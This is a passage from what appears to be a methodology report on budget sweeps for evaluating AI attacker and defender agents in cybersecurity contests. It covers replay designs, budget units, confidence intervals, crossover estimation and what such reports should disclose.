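| Live contest at each defender budget, attacker replayed | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Defender hardens first, both sides cut back afterwards | 150 | 600 | 750 |

The 750-run design depends on several assumptions:

- the defender does nothing once the attack starts;
- neither agent knows its budget, so a smaller one wouldn't have changed how it worked;
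- each saved copy includes everything the defender changed, and the evaluator can restart it;
- every attack begins on a fresh copy, with no memory of earlier attacks.

The evaluator also has to check that each saved system still works, since a copy made halfway through a repair may not even start.

With only one attack per frozen system, the evaluator can't tell whether an attack failed because the system was well hardened or because the attacker was unlucky. A second attack on each system would help distinguish the two, but would require 600 more runs.

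A grid is worth the extra runs because two separate curves can't show how one side's budget changes the value of the other's. In Bono's model, for example, more AI defense increases what an attacker gains from more AI, because there is more defense to erode.

### Why replay fails in a live contest

As with the Hack The Box matches, nobody can work out from the log of a live contest what would have happened with a smaller defender budget, because the attacker was reacting to the defender's actions. For example, if the defender changes a stolen password after using 12 million tokens, the log doesn't reveal how far the attacker would have got with that password if the defender's budget had run out first.

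The attacker's budget is easier to replay. Nothing that happens after the attacker's ten-millionth token can change whether it had broken in by then. The evaluator can therefore run one set of live contests for each defender budget, with the attacker at its largest budget, and read off the results for smaller attacker budgets from the same contests. This takes 600 contests instead of 2,400.

The shortcut works only if the agents don't know their budgets and success is defined as getting in. If the defender can still win by removing the intruder or restoring the service, the result depends on what happens after the cut-off, and each pair of budgets needs its own contests.

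### Choosing the range and the units

The range of budgets should follow from a description of who is attacking and who is defending. For example, an online shop might be able to spend $200 on hardening each release and worry about attackers ranging from a novice with $5 to a criminal group with $5,000. Sensible budgets would be $5, $50, $500 and $5,000 for the attacker, and $2, $20, $200 and $2,000 for the defender. Including the $2,000 budget would show whether the shop should spend more. McFadyen and colleagues similarly say that the low end of a curve indicates what attackers with few resources could do, and the high end what well-resourced groups could do.

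In the design where the defender hardens first, testing extra attacker budgets requires no more attacks, but each extra defender budget requires another 150, so the defender's range needs to be chosen more carefully. A small pilot can show whether the lowest budget is too low to have any effect and whether the highest still makes a difference.

An evaluator has to pick one unit for the cap but should log tokens, money and time at every important event. Token counts stay valid when prices change, but they don't show what an attack would cost on a different model. Money lets evaluators compare different models, but only until prices change. Only time shows whether a defender could have finished before the attacker got in.

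Converting between budget units afterwards is laborious and approximate. To put published limits on one scale, McFadyen and colleagues had to measure token use in their own runs. They estimated that a 250-turn limit on SWE-Bench Pro was equivalent to about 16 million tokens, and a 3.3-hour limit on TerminalBench to about 7.3 million.

A study should also report resources that fall outside the cap. Schloegel and colleagues found eight papers that gave fuzzers unequal computing resources. In four of them, the new fuzzer got time to analyze the program before its clock started. The dollar figures that Kassianik and colleagues report for their test leave out servers, storage and the time an analyst would spend reviewing the agent's answers.

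### Intervals for a success rate

The Wilson interval gives a range for the true success rate:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded in three of ten runs on AISI's simulated network, which gives an interval of about 11% to 60%. The newer checkpoint succeeded in six of ten, which gives about 31% to 83%. The Clopper-Pearson method is more conservative and gives wider intervals.

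Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared methods for calculating confidence intervals on simulated test results where they knew the true success rate. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider Clopper-Pearson wider than necessary. The usual method, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gave intervals that were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If an attacker fails all five runs, this method gives an interval from 0% to 0%, while Wilson gives 0% to 43%.

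All these formulas assume independent runs, but the runs in a sweep aren't independent, because the 150 results in each cell of the grid come from only 30 systems. Suppose the attacker succeeds in 75 of the 150. If the runs were independent, the Wilson interval would be 42% to 58%. At the other extreme, the attacker always breaks into half of the systems and never into the rest. The repeats then add no information about other systems, and the interval for 15 successes in 30 is 33% to 67%.

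The difference can be much larger. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models play strategic games, allowing for trials that shared a prompt and a game made the intervals for individual models a median of 4.1 times wider.

It therefore usually pays to add systems rather than repeats. If the correlation between repeats on the same system is ρ and each system gets m repeats, the runs are worth about

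runs / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, 150 runs are worth 50 if they consist of five repeats on 30 systems, and 100 if they consist of two repeats on 75. Building 45 more realistic systems may, of course, cost more than the runs.

### Intervals for a crossover

To estimate the uncertainty of a crossover, the evaluator can resample by task. Each resample draws 30 systems at random from the original 30, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It includes all of each drawn system's repeats at every budget. The evaluator recalculates the crossover for each of several thousand resamples and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Kassianik and colleagues resample this way for their budget comparisons, keeping all three repeats of each task together and using the same tasks on both sides of each comparison.

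Some resamples won't contain a crossover, and discarding them makes the answer look more certain than it is. Take these invented results for an attacker and defender with equal budgets:

| Tokens for each side | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 30% |
| 2 million | 40% |
| 10 million | 48% |
| 50 million | 58% |

The crossover, where half of the attacks succeed and the sides are level, is at about 14 million tokens. If chance moves the whole curve up or down with a standard error of 7.5 percentage points, which is plausible for 30 systems, the attacker never reaches 50% within the tested range in about 14% of resamples. Dropping those resamples gives a 95% interval of about 0.9 million to 45 million tokens, which makes it look as if the test had located the crossover. If the evaluator keeps them and counts each as a crossover above 50 million, the interval runs from 0.9 million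 to somewhere beyond 50 million, which correctly shows that the crossover may lie outside the tested range.

If the measured curves don't cross, the report should give the range of budgets tested and the share of resamples in which the curves crossed. If they cross more than once, reporting a single crossover budget would be misleading.

Resampling is unreliable with few tasks. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against it for tests with fewer than 100 items, and Bowyer and colleagues found that resampled intervals contained the true value too rarely. With 30 systems, the resampled interval is probably too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues suggest Bayesian models for grouped data, because these models can represent differences between groups directly.

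### What a report should contain

AISI wants evaluators to disclose their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell a weak model from a restrictive test. Some organizations do this, but not consistently. A report on a two-sided sweep should also state:

- the budgets of both sides, how the evaluator chose them and whether the agents knew them;
- how many runs reached each cap, including caps on messages and submissions;
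- what counted as success for each side, and how the evaluator checked that defended systems still worked;
- how many runs ended in refusals or technical failures;
- the model versions, scaffold, tools and starting information on each side;
- what feedback the agents received and how often they could try again;
- whether more budget was still helping each side at the largest amount tested.

For the defender, the last item means checking whether break-ins were still becoming rarer as its budget grew.

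A report should define what it counts as a refusal. Kassianik and colleagues counted a refusal on an attack task only if the run failed. In the investigations, they counted any refusal, even if the agent went on to answer correctly. Both definitions are defensible, but the difference makes the two refusal rates hard to compare. They also counted six of MiniMax M3's 117 attack runs as failures because of errors in the connection to the model. Counting those runs as failures is reasonable for a company choosing a service, but it slightly understates what the model can do.

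Publishing the result of every run, with its spending, would let readers apply other caps and success rules for themselves.

### Cost, comparison and choice of range

A sweep costs more than a single test, though the difference can be modest. AISI's 50-million-token runs cost $10 on average, and at that rate the 750-run design would cost about $7,500. The full set of live contests would cost up to $48,000, or less, because most of the runs have smaller caps. An evaluator who can't afford four defender budgets could use only the smallest and the largest. That takes 450 runs and still gives the attacker's whole curve against a lightly hardened system and a thoroughly hardened one. The evaluator can also test a new attacker against all 600 frozen systems without new defender runs, as long as the systems have stayed private.

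Grids are also harder to compare than single scores. An evaluator can name one or two headline figures before the test, such as the attacker's success when both sides have $50, and publish the rest of the grid alongside them. Reducing the whole curve to one number is riskier. Klees and colleagues considered using the area under the curve, which gives more weight to early discoveries. A fuzzer that finds one crash per second for five seconds scores 12.5, while one that finds five crashes in the last second scores 2.5, although both end with five. The area can even be larger for a steady fuzzer that finds five crashes than for one that finds ten at the end, so the researchers concluded that it can't replace the plot.

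McFadyen and colleagues recommend tracking progress by comparing generations of models at matched budgets within a wide, shared range. A budget sweep allows this because an evaluator can give successive attackers the same set of budgets. The grid also includes the four cells in which attacker and defender have equal budgets.

A more serious worry is that an evaluator could choose a range that favors one side. In the invented results above, someone who wanted defense to look strong could stop at 10 million tokens, where the attacker succeeds 48% of the time. But readers would see that the attacker had gained eight points since the previous budget and was close to matching the defender. A single test at 10 million would give the same 48% without showing that trend. A sweep can still mislead if the evaluator picks the unit or the range after seeing the results, so it is best to publish both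 beforehand. Using the same range across organizations would limit the evaluator's choice even further.

### When one budget is enough

Sometimes testing a larger budget can't change the decision. Suppose a company will delay a release if attackers can break into more than 20% of its test systems. If an attacker with $10 clearly exceeds that rate, the company doesn't need to test $100, because more money can only add successes. If the rate at $10 is low, the company would still need to test $100, because the larger budget could raise the rate above 20%.

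A single budget is also enough if an earlier sweep has shown that a larger one would make little difference. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, McFadyen and colleagues found that going from about 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points on average. An evaluator who reruns such a test every week to catch regressions can reasonably use the smaller budget, but needs to repeat the sweep when a new model or scaffold arrives.
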